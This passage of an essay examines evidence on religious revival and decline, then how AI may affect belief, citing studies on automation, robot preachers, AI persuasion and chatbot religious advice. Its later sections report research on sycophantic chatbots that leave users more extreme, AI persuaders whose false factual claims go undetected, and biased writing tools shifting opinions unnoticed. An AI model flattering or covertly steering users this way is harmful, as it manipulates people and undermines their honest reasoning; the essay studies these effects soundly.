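In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on two surveys by the polling company YouGov. According to Premier Christian News, the report found that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales rose from 8% to 12% of adults between 2018 and 2024, and from 4% to 16% among those aged 18 to 24.

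YouGov's respondents had signed up to answer surveys for rewards, so they were not a random sample. Some people on such panels answer without reading the questions, or pretend to be someone they are not. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* describes an earlier test in which 12% of young respondents on an American panel of this kind said they were licensed to pilot a nuclear submarine. Young respondents on these panels are also especially likely to answer "yes" whatever the question.

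A few bogus respondents can create the appearance of a revival. If 6% of young adults really attend church monthly, but one in ten respondents is bogus and always answers "yes", the survey will show about 15% attending. If fraud also increased between the two surveys, as it has in online polling generally, the result will look like a rise in churchgoing.

Random samples showed no such rise. In Britain's Labour Force Survey, which interviews more than 50,000 people a quarter, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who identified as Christian fell from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in summer 2025. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) reports that in the British Social Attitudes survey, weekly churchgoing fell from 8% of adults in 2018 to 5% in 2025, when it was 4% among those under 35. NatCen, the research institute that runs the survey, replaced face-to-face interviews with mostly online ones in 2020.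 People may be more willing to admit online that they skip church, so the change of method could explain part of the fall since 2018. But the method has stayed much the same since 2020, and attendance among the young has barely changed in that time.

On 26 March 2026 the Bible Society withdrew its "Quiet Revival" report. YouGov had found fraudulent respondents in the age groups the study emphasized, and admitted it had not applied some of its checks properly. The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report* (2026) quotes David Voas, who said experts had spent most of a year warning the society about bogus respondents. The society still believes a revival is under way and has arranged a repeat survey and other surveys with random samples.

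Its newer evidence shows that young Christians practise more than older ones, but this was also true before the pandemic. Young people who don't practise now tend to stop calling themselves Christian, so those who still do are more committed on average. Only 25% of adults under 35 identify as Christian, and 26% of those attend church monthly, which is between 6% and 7% of the age group. Among people aged 55 and over, 52% identify as Christian and 20% of those attend monthly, or about 10% of the age group. Some congregations look younger than they did, which NatCen attributes mostly to the loss of older members. Weekly churchgoing among people aged 70 and over fell from 18% to 9% between 2017 and 2025.

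American claims of revival have a similar weakness. The Barna Group, a Christian research company, reported from opt-in surveys that young adults had become the most engaged churchgoers. Christian Today's *New study casts doubt on talk of religious revival in US* describes a survey of about 40,000 randomly sampled people, which found that religious affiliation had changed little in the past year. National surveys can miss revivals in particular towns or churches, but these would not explain a national trend.

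### Birth rates and retention

Religion can also grow without winning anyone back. In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued that strict religious groups will eventually halt secularization because they have many children and keep most of them, while secular people have too few children to replace themselves. A simple formula captures the argument. If women in a group have F children on average and a share R of those children stay in the group as adults, each generation is larger than the last by a factor of

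G = (F / 2) × R

This leaves out converts and deaths in childhood. F is divided by 2 because each child has two parents.

The ultra-Orthodox, or Haredim, are the most closely studied example. There were about 1.45 million ultra-Orthodox Israelis in 2025, or 14.3% of the population, with 6.5 children per woman, according to figures from the Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, reported by Israel National News. The institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* estimates that about 13.3% of people aged 20 to 64 who were raised ultra-Orthodox have left, so about 87% have stayed. At these rates, each generation is about 2.8 times as large as the one before. With 27 years between generations, the population grows by a little under 4% a year, close to the rate the institute has reported.

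Israel's national-religious Jews are a useful comparison. They are observant, but they serve in the army and mostly work and study alongside secular people. They have about four children per woman, according to official figures. Pew Research Center found that 9% of all Israeli Jews had grown up in this group and left it, while 3% had joined. If about 13% belong to it now, as an earlier Pew survey found, then about 10% were raised in it and stayed, which is about 53% of everyone raised in it.

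| Group | Children per woman | Share who stay | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Orthodox Israelis | 6.5 | 87% | 2.8 |
| North American Amish | about 6 | about 85% | 2.6 |
| National-religious Israelis | about 4 | about 53% | 1.1 |
| A secular population that loses nobody | 1.6 | 100% | 0.8 |

Converts raise the national-religious figure to about 1.4, close to the 1.5 for Israel as a whole, where women have about three children. This explains why a survey reported by The Jewish Press (2017) found that the group's share of the population had stayed flat despite its high birth rate. The organization behind the survey campaigns for a greater role for Judaism and had a reason to present the trend as alarming, but Pew's figures are consistent with its finding.

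Both Israeli groups live under the same government and face the same wars, so neither security nor general state policy towards religion easily explains why one loses about half its children and the other about an eighth. Separation is a likelier reason. Ultra-Orthodox schools often teach boys little besides religious texts, which makes it hard to earn a living outside the community. The Times of Israel's *'Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle'* reports that this community became more closed from the 1970s and fewer people left as leaving became harder. The groups also differ in doctrine and in how much they demand, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of separation.

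The ultra-Orthodox may not keep growing at this rate. All Israel News reports that their fertility has fallen from about 7.3 to 6.2 children per woman in two decades, and links the fall to housing costs and to more women getting a higher education. If fertility dropped to four children per woman and a quarter of those children left the community, the ultra-Orthodox would grow no faster than Israel as a whole. Growth may also make their separation harder to maintain, because a country can more easily exempt a small minority from the army than a large share of its potential recruits. The ultra-Orthodox already account for 23.5% of Israelis eligible for military service, and the Israel Democracy Institute expects that share to reach 40% by 2050.

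The institute expects the ultra-Orthodox to make up 24.4% of all Israelis by 2050. An earlier official projection put them at about half of Israeli Jews by 2059, but the Taub Center's *Are Israeli Jews Becoming More Secular?* (2018) suggested that that projection had not fully accounted for some demographic shifts.

Kaufmann's arithmetic is sound, but a group that starts small takes a long time to become a large share of the population. The Amish are a little over 0.1% of Americans. At their present growth rate, they would need about 125 years to reach 10%, even if the rest of the population stopped growing, and they would have to preserve their way of life throughout. Israel is further along. A growing share of young Israelis come from very religious families, which is partly why Stolz and colleagues treat the country as an outlier. Meanwhile, the secular population has gained people from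 moderately religious groups, so individual Israelis can be leaving religion while births make the country more religious.

### High-fertility Africa

High fertility is normal across whole countries in sub-Saharan Africa and doesn't depend on closed communities. Women there have a little over four children on average, and nearly everyone has a religion, so the region's population growth offsets religious decline elsewhere.

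Defenders of the secular transition model reply that most African countries have barely begun the transition. But fertility in the region has fallen from more than six children per woman around 1990, and the schooling and better health that lower it are among the changes expected to weaken religion. If the model is right, clear age gaps in attendance should appear in the African countries where birth rates have fallen furthest. The reply will be hard to defend if religion stays equally strong among the young after another generation of development.

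### Pentecostal conversion

Pentecostalism has grown by converting people, so differences in birth rates cannot fully account for its growth. Pew's 2014 survey of Latin America found that 84% of adults had been raised Catholic, but only 69% were Catholic when surveyed. Another 9% had been raised Protestant, while 19% were now Protestant, most of them Pentecostal. The share with no religion was 4% in childhood and 8% at the time of the survey.

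Most of that Protestant growth came from people who already had a religion, and the overall religious share fell from 96% to 92%. But Latin American Protestants attend services much more often than Catholics, so conversion probably increased participation, which affiliation figures don't measure. The secular-transition model predicts that participation declines first, so this is an exception, at least for the generation that converted.

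South Korea's experience suggests that such an exception may not last. Protestant churches, many of them Pentecostal in style, grew rapidly there while the country industrialized. But by 2021, Gallup Korea found that 60% of adults had no religion, including nearly four-fifths of those in their twenties. The churches were very good at recruiting adults, but this did not ensure that the adults' grandchildren would stay. If Latin America follows the same course, attendance should fall among people raised in Pentecostal families. Researchers could test this now by comparing their attendance with that of converts of the same age.

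### The Islamic revival

From the 1970s, more women in countries such as Egypt covered their hair, the number of mosques grew, and Islamist parties gained support. University students were prominent in the movement, which seems to conflict with the view that education weakens religion. A defender of secularization theory could answer that schooling still reduces religiosity on average, but few people in 1960 predicted that a devout student movement would be so influential.

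The age gaps that Stolz and colleagues found in Muslim-majority countries suggest an early stage of the transition, but surveys over time are less clear. In the Arab Barometer's polls of the Middle East and North Africa, the share of people calling themselves "not religious" rose from 8% to 13% between 2013 and 2018–19, but part of that rise had reversed by 2021–22, especially among the young.

Another reply is Steve Bruce's idea of cultural defence, that religion can resist decline where it sets a people apart from a threatening neighbour or foreign ruler. This could apply to Catholic Poland, the post-Soviet revival of Orthodoxy, and Muslims who associated secular government with colonial powers or dictators. It also implies that religion should weaken when the threat recedes, as it did in Poland after 1989.

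Together, these replies can account for almost any religious country, since it may be at an early stage, in a conflict, or both. The rich Gulf monarchies are harder to explain. Their citizens have had modern medicine, generous welfare and mass schooling for about half a century, yet public religiosity remains very high. Their governments also punish open unbelief, so surveys there may overstate conviction. A Muslim-majority country would be strong evidence against a general law of decline if it had been rich and peaceful for two generations, its people had been free to leave Islam throughout, and the young were as religious as the old, but no country yet meets all of these conditions.

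### Protections that a secular creed could copy

In the most durable of these cases, people who leave the religion lose more than a belief. An ultra-Orthodox man who leaves may lose his friends, his family's approval and the only work he trained for. A Pole who left the Church under communism gave up part of what distinguished the nation from its rulers. Children therefore grow up among people who have strong reasons to stay. This protection doesn't depend on belief in a god, so a political or moral creed could in principle gain it too.

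In Israel's kibbutzim, an intense upbringing was not enough to keep people who had attractive alternatives. These mostly secular socialist communities had a strong common ideology, shared property, and for decades raised children together. But their schools also prepared members for life outside, and the economist Ran Abramitzky found that the more educated and skilled were more likely to leave. After a financial crisis in the 1980s, most kibbutzim gave up equal sharing.

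Most of these protections suit minorities better than a dominant value system. A closed community can keep its children away from the surrounding society. When nearly everyone professes a creed, its followers cannot separate themselves from the country's universities, employers and dissenters without isolating the whole country. They also have few outsiders to convert, and their birth rate will be close to the national average. National identity is the exception, because it can bind a majority as well as a minority. Where a creed depends on it, much of that protection may last only as long as people feel the nation is under threat.

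## How AI could change security and the need for reassurance

AI could make life much safer, through better medicine and cheaper goods, or it could put many people out of work and frighten the rest. According to the security explanation, religion should weaken in the first case and strengthen in the second. Nobody can test this yet for advanced AI, but there is evidence from earlier automation, most of it in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), in which Jackson, Yam and colleagues combined four sets of survey data with an experiment.

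### Robots, programmers and belief in God

| Sample | Measure of automation | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 68 countries, 2006–2019 | Industrial robots in use | The share calling religion important in daily life fell about 3% a decade where robots were common and hardly changed where they were rare |
| 110 US metropolitan areas, 2008–2016 | Growth in industrial robots, 2010–2015 | The share calling religion important fell about 3% a decade where growth was fast, with no clear change where it was slow |
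| 69,021 New Zealanders, 2009–2020 | Importance of programming in a person's occupation | People one standard deviation above average had 45% lower odds of believing in God |
| 238 workers at an Indonesian food company, over three weeks | How often they dealt with AI in the past week | Those who used AI more were less religious a week later (correlation −.24) |
| 1,371 people in an experiment | Reading about advances in AI or in other science | Religious conviction was 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale after reading about AI |

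In the first two rows, "common" and "fast" mean one standard deviation above average, and "rare" and "slow" mean one below.

The comparison of countries controlled for income, population, mobile phones, access to electricity, and attitudes to issues such as divorce and abortion. Robot use predicted how fast religion declined, but none of these factors did. Countries with more liberal attitudes to divorce and abortion were less religious, but religion did not decline faster in them. This fits poorly with Inglehart's later theory that changing norms drove the recent decline in religion.

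Industrial robots are a poor stand-in for AI, however, and most people in a country with many of them never see one. Robots used in mining alone predicted religious decline about as well as all robots together, which suggests that the robot count may reflect something else about industrial economies. Education is one possibility, because there is better evidence that it reduces religiosity than that robots do. The comparison of American cities controlled for income, unemployment, population and how often people moved house, but neither comparison controlled for education.

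The New Zealand data are more informative because the survey followed individuals over time. The researchers looked up how much programming each person's occupation required and used this to measure exposure to AI. This measure is imperfect, because a web developer in 2012 could write code all day without using AI. The researchers controlled for age, sex, income, political views and how much the occupation involved other sciences.

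The 45% figure refers to odds, not probability. If an average worker had a 50% chance of believing in God, someone one standard deviation higher on programming would have a chance of about 35%. Much of that gap could exist because less religious people choose jobs that involve more programming. In surveys of many countries, Jackson and colleagues found that religious people viewed automation less favourably than others did. But *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* cites evidence that more religious people trust AI more.

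The effect was far smaller when the study followed the same people as their work changed, which avoids most of this problem. Among 5,542 people who answered at least six rounds of the survey, the odds ratio was 0.98, which would lower a 50% chance of belief to 49.5%. Belief in God among respondents fell from 61% to 41% during the study, but the average importance of programming in their jobs rose only from about 13 to 15 on a 100-point scale, so people taking up programming was not the main cause of the decline.

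In the Indonesian study, the link with AI use remained after the researchers controlled for workers' initial religiosity. But they measured religiosity with different questions in the first and second weeks, so they did not directly observe anyone becoming less religious.

The experiment assigned people at random, but its result has another possible explanation. One group read about ChatGPT, artificial X-ray images and farm equipment that makes its own decisions. The other read about sign language in the brain, vitamin D and skin cancer, and how plants breathe. Participants then rated whether each text strengthened their religious conviction or made them feel closer to God. Reading about plants may well make a believer feel closer to God, while reading about a chatbot has no particular effect. Every participant read one set of texts or the other, so there was no baseline to show whether AI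 weakened anyone's faith.

Together, the five studies make a link between automation and religious decline plausible, but the best long-term evidence suggests it is very small. All the survey data predate the wide use of chatbots. Repeating the country comparison with figures on chatbot use since 2022, and controlling for education, would be a much better test of whether AI itself matters.

### Problems that people used to take to God

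Jackson and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles the security theory. People have long used religion to get practical results. Shamans forecast the weather and chose cures, and Christians pray more when they are ill or short of money. If machines seem able to solve these problems, people have less reason to pray about them. Unlike the security theory, this explanation depends on how powerful people think the technology is, whether or not it has made their own lives safer.

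The researchers argue that ordinary science has not had this effect because people see it as working within the laws of nature, while they see AI as going beyond them. To test this, they surveyed 76 business executives, some before a day-long seminar on AI and some after it. Those surveyed afterward were more likely to agree that AI lets humans "break" the laws of nature. Among the very religious, those surveyed afterward also thought prayer mattered less at work.

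Robots' effect on workers' anxiety helps distinguish this account from the security theory. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots* describes research in which people who worked with robots, or just read about them, reported more anxiety and job insecurity. If insecurity makes people religious, robots should have slowed religious decline. So if automation did speed it up, either people's belief in the machines' abilities outweighed their fear for their jobs, or some third process was at work. Jackson and colleagues found some support for one such process, in which jobs in AI direct attention to how things work and away from why they exist.

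People also go to religion for moral guidance, and Chicago Booth's *Where AI Thrives, Religion May Struggle* calls it an open question whether they would accept it from AI. Some already do. In two surveys of 695 Americans in 2025, *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of .31 and .33.

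The main reason seems to be that religious people ask for more moral advice in general. Their habit of consulting 13 other sources, none of them religious or AI, accounted for 81% of the link in the first survey and 66% in the second. This is evidence against the simple story that people turn to chatbots because they have given up on God. It doesn't rule out a slower replacement, which surveys taken at one time can't detect. Someone who consults both a priest and a chatbot today may stop consulting the priest in a few years.

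### Preachers who risk nothing

If the theory of credibility-enhancing displays is right, a machine should make a poor preacher. It can recite doctrine perfectly, but it has no faith and gives up nothing for the religion. Three studies in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, by Jackson, Yam and colleagues, tested this prediction.

The first study took place at Kodaiji, a 400-year-old Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar delivers a 25-minute sermon. The researchers paid 398 visitors 1,000 yen (about $8) each for completing a survey, and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Of those who had heard a human preacher, 80% gave something, compared with 68% of those who had heard Mindar. But visitors had chosen which building to enter, and only 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preacher's. The difference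 in giving persisted when the researchers controlled for belief and earlier donations, but the two audiences may have differed in other ways.

In a study at a Taoist temple in Singapore, a human and a robot preached the same sermon on different days, chosen at random. Visitors who heard the robot donated about a quarter less than those who heard the human. They also rated their preacher as less credible, by more than a point on a five-point scale, and thought less of the temple. The study had 239 participants but lasted only two weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected the result more than the statistics imply.

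The third study used a written sermon instead of a robot. All 274 participants, who were American Christians, read the same text, but some were told that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. Those who thought AI had written it expected to feel less committed to their religion if they heard it in church, scoring 5.4 out of 10 compared with 6.4 for the others. The gap in how credible they found the author was much larger, at 4.4 compared with 7.6.

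These results fit the theory, but a sermon from a robot is also strange and may be hard to like. In the American study, people found the AI author less likable as well as less credible, and both seemed to contribute to the lower commitment. None of the studies followed people beyond a single sermon. The third study came before ChatGPT, so its participants had little experience of talking to machines. People who have confided in a chatbot for years might react differently.

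A correct diagnosis helps a patient whether or not whoever gives it is sincere. If the theory holds, AI should therefore replace religion's practical help more easily than its teaching about God or the afterlife, which people can't check, so they have to judge the speaker instead. A church that used AI to preach might lose credibility even without outside pressure.

### If AI brings abundance

Suppose AI makes food, energy and medical care cheap nearly everywhere, and few children die and few families fear poverty. According to the security explanation, religion would then decline, but mainly in places where life is dangerous now. If Molteni is right that security matters only up to a threshold, more wealth would have little effect on religion in Denmark. Religion could decline much more in Niger and Mali, which have hardly begun to secularize, if the gains reached them.

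The change would also be slow if security affects religion through upbringing. In a hypothetical country that becomes safe in 2030, where every age group is the same size and everyone dies at 80, people raised entirely in safety would start turning 18 in 2048 and wouldn't make up half of all adults until 2079. In a young, growing population this would happen sooner, but it would still take decades. AI might transform an economy in ten years, with most of its effects on religion appearing only after mid-century.

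The size of those effects is much less certain. *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God* (Lang, Palíšek and Chvaja, 2026) tested the upbringing version directly with a survey that began with 3,370 American teenagers in 2002–03 and followed them to ages 23 to 28. Teenagers from richer families were more likely to lose their belief in God later, but the association was small. The result may understate the effect of a whole country becoming safe, because rich and poor American teenagers share much of the same culture. But the evidence for whole countries is no stronger. *Modern social conditions are not the cause of decrease in religiosity* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of values surveys from 1989 to 2020, which found that rises in a country's security, education and urban living did not predict falling religiosity.

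Abundance also might not feel like security. A family whose income depends on a government payment, or on the goodwill of a few AI companies, could live comfortably and still worry that the payments might stop. Norris and Inglehart attributed American religiosity to similar worries. If they are right, AI's effect on religion will depend on both how much it produces and how reliably people receive the benefits.

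Even then, people would need some reassurance. The death of a partner is the one misfortune that fairly consistently makes adults a little more religious, and better medicine would only postpone it. A large increase in healthy lifespan might weaken this source of religion more than any increase in wealth, but people in no society have lived long enough to test this.

### If AI brings job loss and fear

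In the opposite scenario, AI takes over most paid work faster than people can find other ways to live, and many of them expect things to get worse. A simple reading of the security explanation predicts a religious revival.

Past hardship gives little support to this prediction, since neither recessions nor falls in household income have clearly made Europeans more religious. The evidence for a lasting effect is strongest for war. Lang and colleagues cite research that found higher religiosity even several years after a conflict. But they also cite a study of 26 European countries in which people who grew up during a violent conflict scored only about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of religiosity. If growing up during a war has so small an effect, there is little reason to expect a much larger one from unemployment.

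A permanent loss of work would differ from all of these cases, because recessions and wars end. Parents who expected their children never to find a job might raise them differently from parents waiting for a recovery. This is the best reason to think that past evidence understates the effect, but no historical case could settle whether it does.

A religious revival would be most likely where people still know a religion and have a congregation to join. During the financial crisis of the late 1990s, Indonesians could turn to Qur'an study groups. Unemployed Americans could do something similar, since most still have a religion and many live near an active church. Most eastern Germans would first have to learn a religion and find a congregation. The same shock could therefore make religious countries more religious but have little effect in secular ones. Generous unemployment benefits would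 also weaken the effect if people join congregations mainly for practical help.

Frightened people can also turn to something other than religion. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research by Adam Waytz, one of the psychologists behind the automation studies, and his team. People who felt threatened by automation were more likely to blame immigrants for cultural decay. In one study, participants who imagined losing their jobs to a robot were more likely to say that immigrants should be the first to lose theirs. The security explanation predicts that fear increases the demand for reassurance, but not who will meet it. In a country where few people pray, a nationalist party may be better placed to do so than a church.

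### Creeds that take credit for safety

Religion mostly offers comfort in dangers that it did not cause and is not expected to remove. Many political creeds make a different kind of claim. Supporters of liberal democracy, for example, often credit it with peace and prosperity, and the Chinese Communist Party claims credit for lifting people out of poverty. Security should affect these two sorts of creed in opposite ways:

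| | Life becomes safer | Life becomes more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A creed that people value for its comfort | Weakens as fewer people need it | Gains, mostly where people already know it |
| A creed that people credit with keeping them safe | Holds or gains | Loses support |

A little evidence supports the bottom right-hand cell of the table. *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, from the University of Vienna, describes an experiment in which some participants saw a future where AI replaced human workers and others saw one where it created jobs. The first group expressed significantly less trust in democratic institutions. A drop in trust just after reading about a grim future is much less serious than abandoning democracy, but it is in the direction the table predicts, and the expectation of job losses alone produced it.

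The creed in the bottom left-hand cell is less secure than it looks, because people have to keep crediting it for their prosperity. Those who remember hunger may be grateful to the system that ended it, but their grandchildren are likely to treat having enough food as normal. Younger Soviet emigrants, for example, were less satisfied than older ones despite having lived better. A creed that delivered abundance through AI could face the same problem within two generations, and if the abundance ended, it would have no promise of comfort to offer instead.

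AI could also change whom people credit for their security. If a government distributes the wealth that AI produces, citizens may thank the government, the companies that built the systems, or the systems themselves. Jackson and colleagues' explanation implies that religion loses ground when people come to believe that machines solve their problems, and a political creed that had promised to solve those problems would be compared with machines too. Researchers could begin to test this now by asking patients diagnosed by an AI system whom they thank for the result, and whether their trust in the public health service rose or fell afterwards.

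## How AI could change exposure and competition between value systems

AI could bring people more rival views or fewer. A believer can now ask a chatbot to explain atheism or Buddhism without the neighbours finding out, and a small sect can use AI to write its sermons and answer inquirers. But most people use one of a few models, and the companies or governments that control them can decide what answers the models give. If Berger was right, a dominant value system should erode as exposure to rival views grows. The religious-market model instead predicts that belief grows stronger as suppliers multiply and weakens under a monopoly.

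### How far a conversation moves people

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Talking with a model changed their ratings 41% to 52% more than reading a short message it had written. Giving the model information about the participant so it could tailor its arguments added less than half a point. The most effective instruction to the models was to give plenty of facts and evidence.

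Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with their 54, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

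Five to ten months later, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again.

| Persuader | Effect just after the conversation (points) | Effect 5–10 months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (not significant) |

In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. But people who use chatbots every day could have the same argument many times. Suppose each conversation moves someone 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated change remains a month later. Monthly conversations would move that person at most about 17 points from where they started, because at that point each month's fading would cancel the next gain. The total could be higher if part of each change lasts much longer, or lower if people tire of hearing the same case.

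Religion is probably harder to shift than an opinion on policy, because people who leave a church can lose friends and the approval of family. AI's advantage also came from supplying facts, which help more in arguing about who wrote the Gospels than about whether God exists. Even a large change in ratings may mean little. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories, notes that participants may only be conceding that the particular reasons they gave were wrong. Similarly, a Catholic could concede a point about the Crusades and keep attending Mass.

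AI can also influence people without trying to persuade them. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) describes another study, in which about 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with help from a biased AI system. Their views moved towards its position even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* adds that this happened even to people who accepted none of the system's suggestions, and that about three-quarters of those who had AI help considered its suggestions reasonable and balanced. A company or state that controlled a popular writing tool could therefore favour a creed without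 users noticing, though a single writing session is weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

### What chatbots say about changing religion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 models respond to people considering a change of religion. Each simulated user had belonged to one group all their life and now felt drawn to another. The study covered every possible move between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which gave 3,640 answers. Another model scored each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging the change) to 7 (strongly encouraging it). Six human raters checked a sample of 28 of the answers and mostly agreed with the model's scores.

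On average, the models were more supportive of joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh religions than of leaving them. The reverse was true for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Although the models were fairly encouraging about becoming an atheist, these results show no sign that chatbots push people towards unbelief.

The models also disagreed with one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured Buddhism, for instance, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it. Differences between models, including how each treated particular religions, accounted for about 36% of the variation in scores. Israelsen and colleagues suspect these differences come from the later stages of training, when companies shape how a model behaves. If so, a company could change its model's religious advice fairly easily, perhaps by accident. According to the paper, five providers together hold more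 than 95% of the market, with more than 1.5 billion weekly users.

These results are based on one short message from a user with no history, and the study didn't measure whether such advice changes anyone's religion. Unequal treatment isn't always bias, since some religions don't seek converts and some are hard to leave.

Some believers take religious questions to chatbots. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, quotes a Christian who worried about turning "to ChatGPT more than to God", and found other users testing religious doctrines on AI. Such posts can't show how common this is. Religious organizations have also built their own machines. *How technology is reshaping religion* (Levy, 2024) describes an "AI Jesus" in a Swiss confessional and a robot in a Beijing temple that explains Buddhist principles. It also quotes Pinchas Goldschmidt, president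 of the Conference of European Rabbis, as saying that people who once took a question to the local rabbi now ask Google. Unlike a search engine or general chatbot, the rabbi belonged to the community that made the religion seem obviously true.

### Similar answers from different models

If all the popular models gave similar answers, having several companies to choose from would add little variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argued that models are converging in this way. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most answers compared time to a river. Across 100 open-ended requests, answers from different models were on average 71% to 82% similar in meaning, as measured by computer.

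Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that these figures are less striking than they look. Answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas passed the original paper's main threshold for similarity. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. In a new set of 750 metaphors for time, 80.5% used a river, but others used a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Different prompts also produced more varied answers.

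If the same is true of values, a model can offer unusual views but rarely does unless someone asks. People content with the dominant belief system would mostly get the usual answer, while doubters who pressed for alternatives could find them.

Evidence is mixed on whether people who use AI become more alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined code that programmers submitted to online contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Their coding styles became more alike, but their strategies for solving the problems did not. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), a network of people kept more varied opinions than one that mixed people with AI, where negative opinions disappeared. However, the researchers ran each of those two conditions only once.

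Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people to write paragraphs giving their political opinions, then to edit AI versions until these reflected their views. About 10,000 readers rated both without knowing which was which. The AI-assisted paragraphs seemed more alike on 22 of 29 measures, but they made writers seem more extreme and much more confident. Writers preferred the AI version 63% of the time. Widespread use of such tools could make a dominant creed look more secure than it is, because its lukewarm supporters would sound convinced, and although its critics would sound more convinced too, there are fewer of them.

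Chatbots may also pull opinion towards the views of experts. Burn-Murdoch tested the most widely used ones for *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* and found that all of them nudged people away from extreme positions and towards moderate ones that experts tend to hold. This would help a creed that educated elites share, such as equal rights in most democracies, but could harm a religion in a country where most experts are secular.

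### Chatbots that agree with everyone

People can also use AI to avoid rival views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 participants discussed political topics with chatbots that either agreed with or challenged them. Participants consistently chose the agreeable chatbots, and a brief conversation with one left them more extreme and more certain in their views. Chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect, but participants considered them highly biased and the agreeable ones unbiased.

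Companies that compete for users have a reason to make their chatbots agreeable, so more suppliers could leave each person with less exposure to other views, which complicates the market model's prediction. Christian Smith argued that believers need only a small group who share their faith to sustain it. An agreeable chatbot may be a poor substitute for that group because, unlike a congregation, it would agree just as readily if the believer began to doubt.

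### When models learn from their users

Companies train new models partly on what people say to earlier ones. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could narrow a whole population's beliefs. In their mathematical model, an AI system combines its users' opinions and reports the result back to them. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats the user's own opinion. Users therefore count the same evidence more than once and become too confident, and the system then learns from that confidence.

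The group settles on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much weight the AI system gives each user's opinion, and λ₂ is how much weight each user gives the system's. A weight of 1 means treating another's opinion as being as trustworthy as one's own. Suppose there are 100 users and λ₁ is 0.1. If λ₂ is 0.05, the product is 0.5 and the group eventually finds the truth. If λ₂ is 0.2, the product is 2 and the group becomes confidently wrong.

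A billion users would not automatically make this worse, because a system that learns from more people can give each of them less weight. The result depends on the total weight the system gives its users, multiplied by how much each user trusts it. The model also omits much that could break the loop, such as users talking to one another or realizing that the system is echoing them. It concerns beliefs that can be true or false, whereas a moral code may have no agreed truth, so for value systems the convergence matters more than the error.

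Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who consulted an AI authority over many rounds. On all four topics they tried, opinions converged near one extreme. But the simulated people were language models that had been told how much to trust the authority.

Real conversations gave weaker support. The researchers analysed a year of messages from 167,062 chatbot users and measured how varied their moral, political and religious concepts were. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. Variety also turned downwards after each of three model updates. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The measures also record what people wrote about rather than what they believed, so two users who both ask about abortion look alike even if they disagree completely.

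### Learning about a creed without meeting its followers

A chatbot can describe Buddhism more accurately than most Buddhists could, but using one doesn't give someone a Buddhist neighbour or colleague. AI may therefore increase people's knowledge of rival belief systems much more than it increases the personal contact with believers that Berger and Charles Taylor thought mattered.

Even a chatbot that gives orthodox answers could weaken a creed by replacing the informal conversations among members that may help to sustain it. Someone who takes a moral problem to the chatbot instead of a friend from church has one fewer of these conversations.

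An experiment could separate the effect of encountering rival views from the effect of talking less with fellow believers. Researchers could randomly offer religious students a chatbot that answers from within their own tradition, one that explains several traditions, or no chatbot. If rival views weaken belief, only the second chatbot should weaken it over the following years. If talking less with fellow believers weakens belief, both chatbots should have that effect, as long as they reduce the time students spend in those conversations.

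### Would an AI-run monopoly grow lazy?

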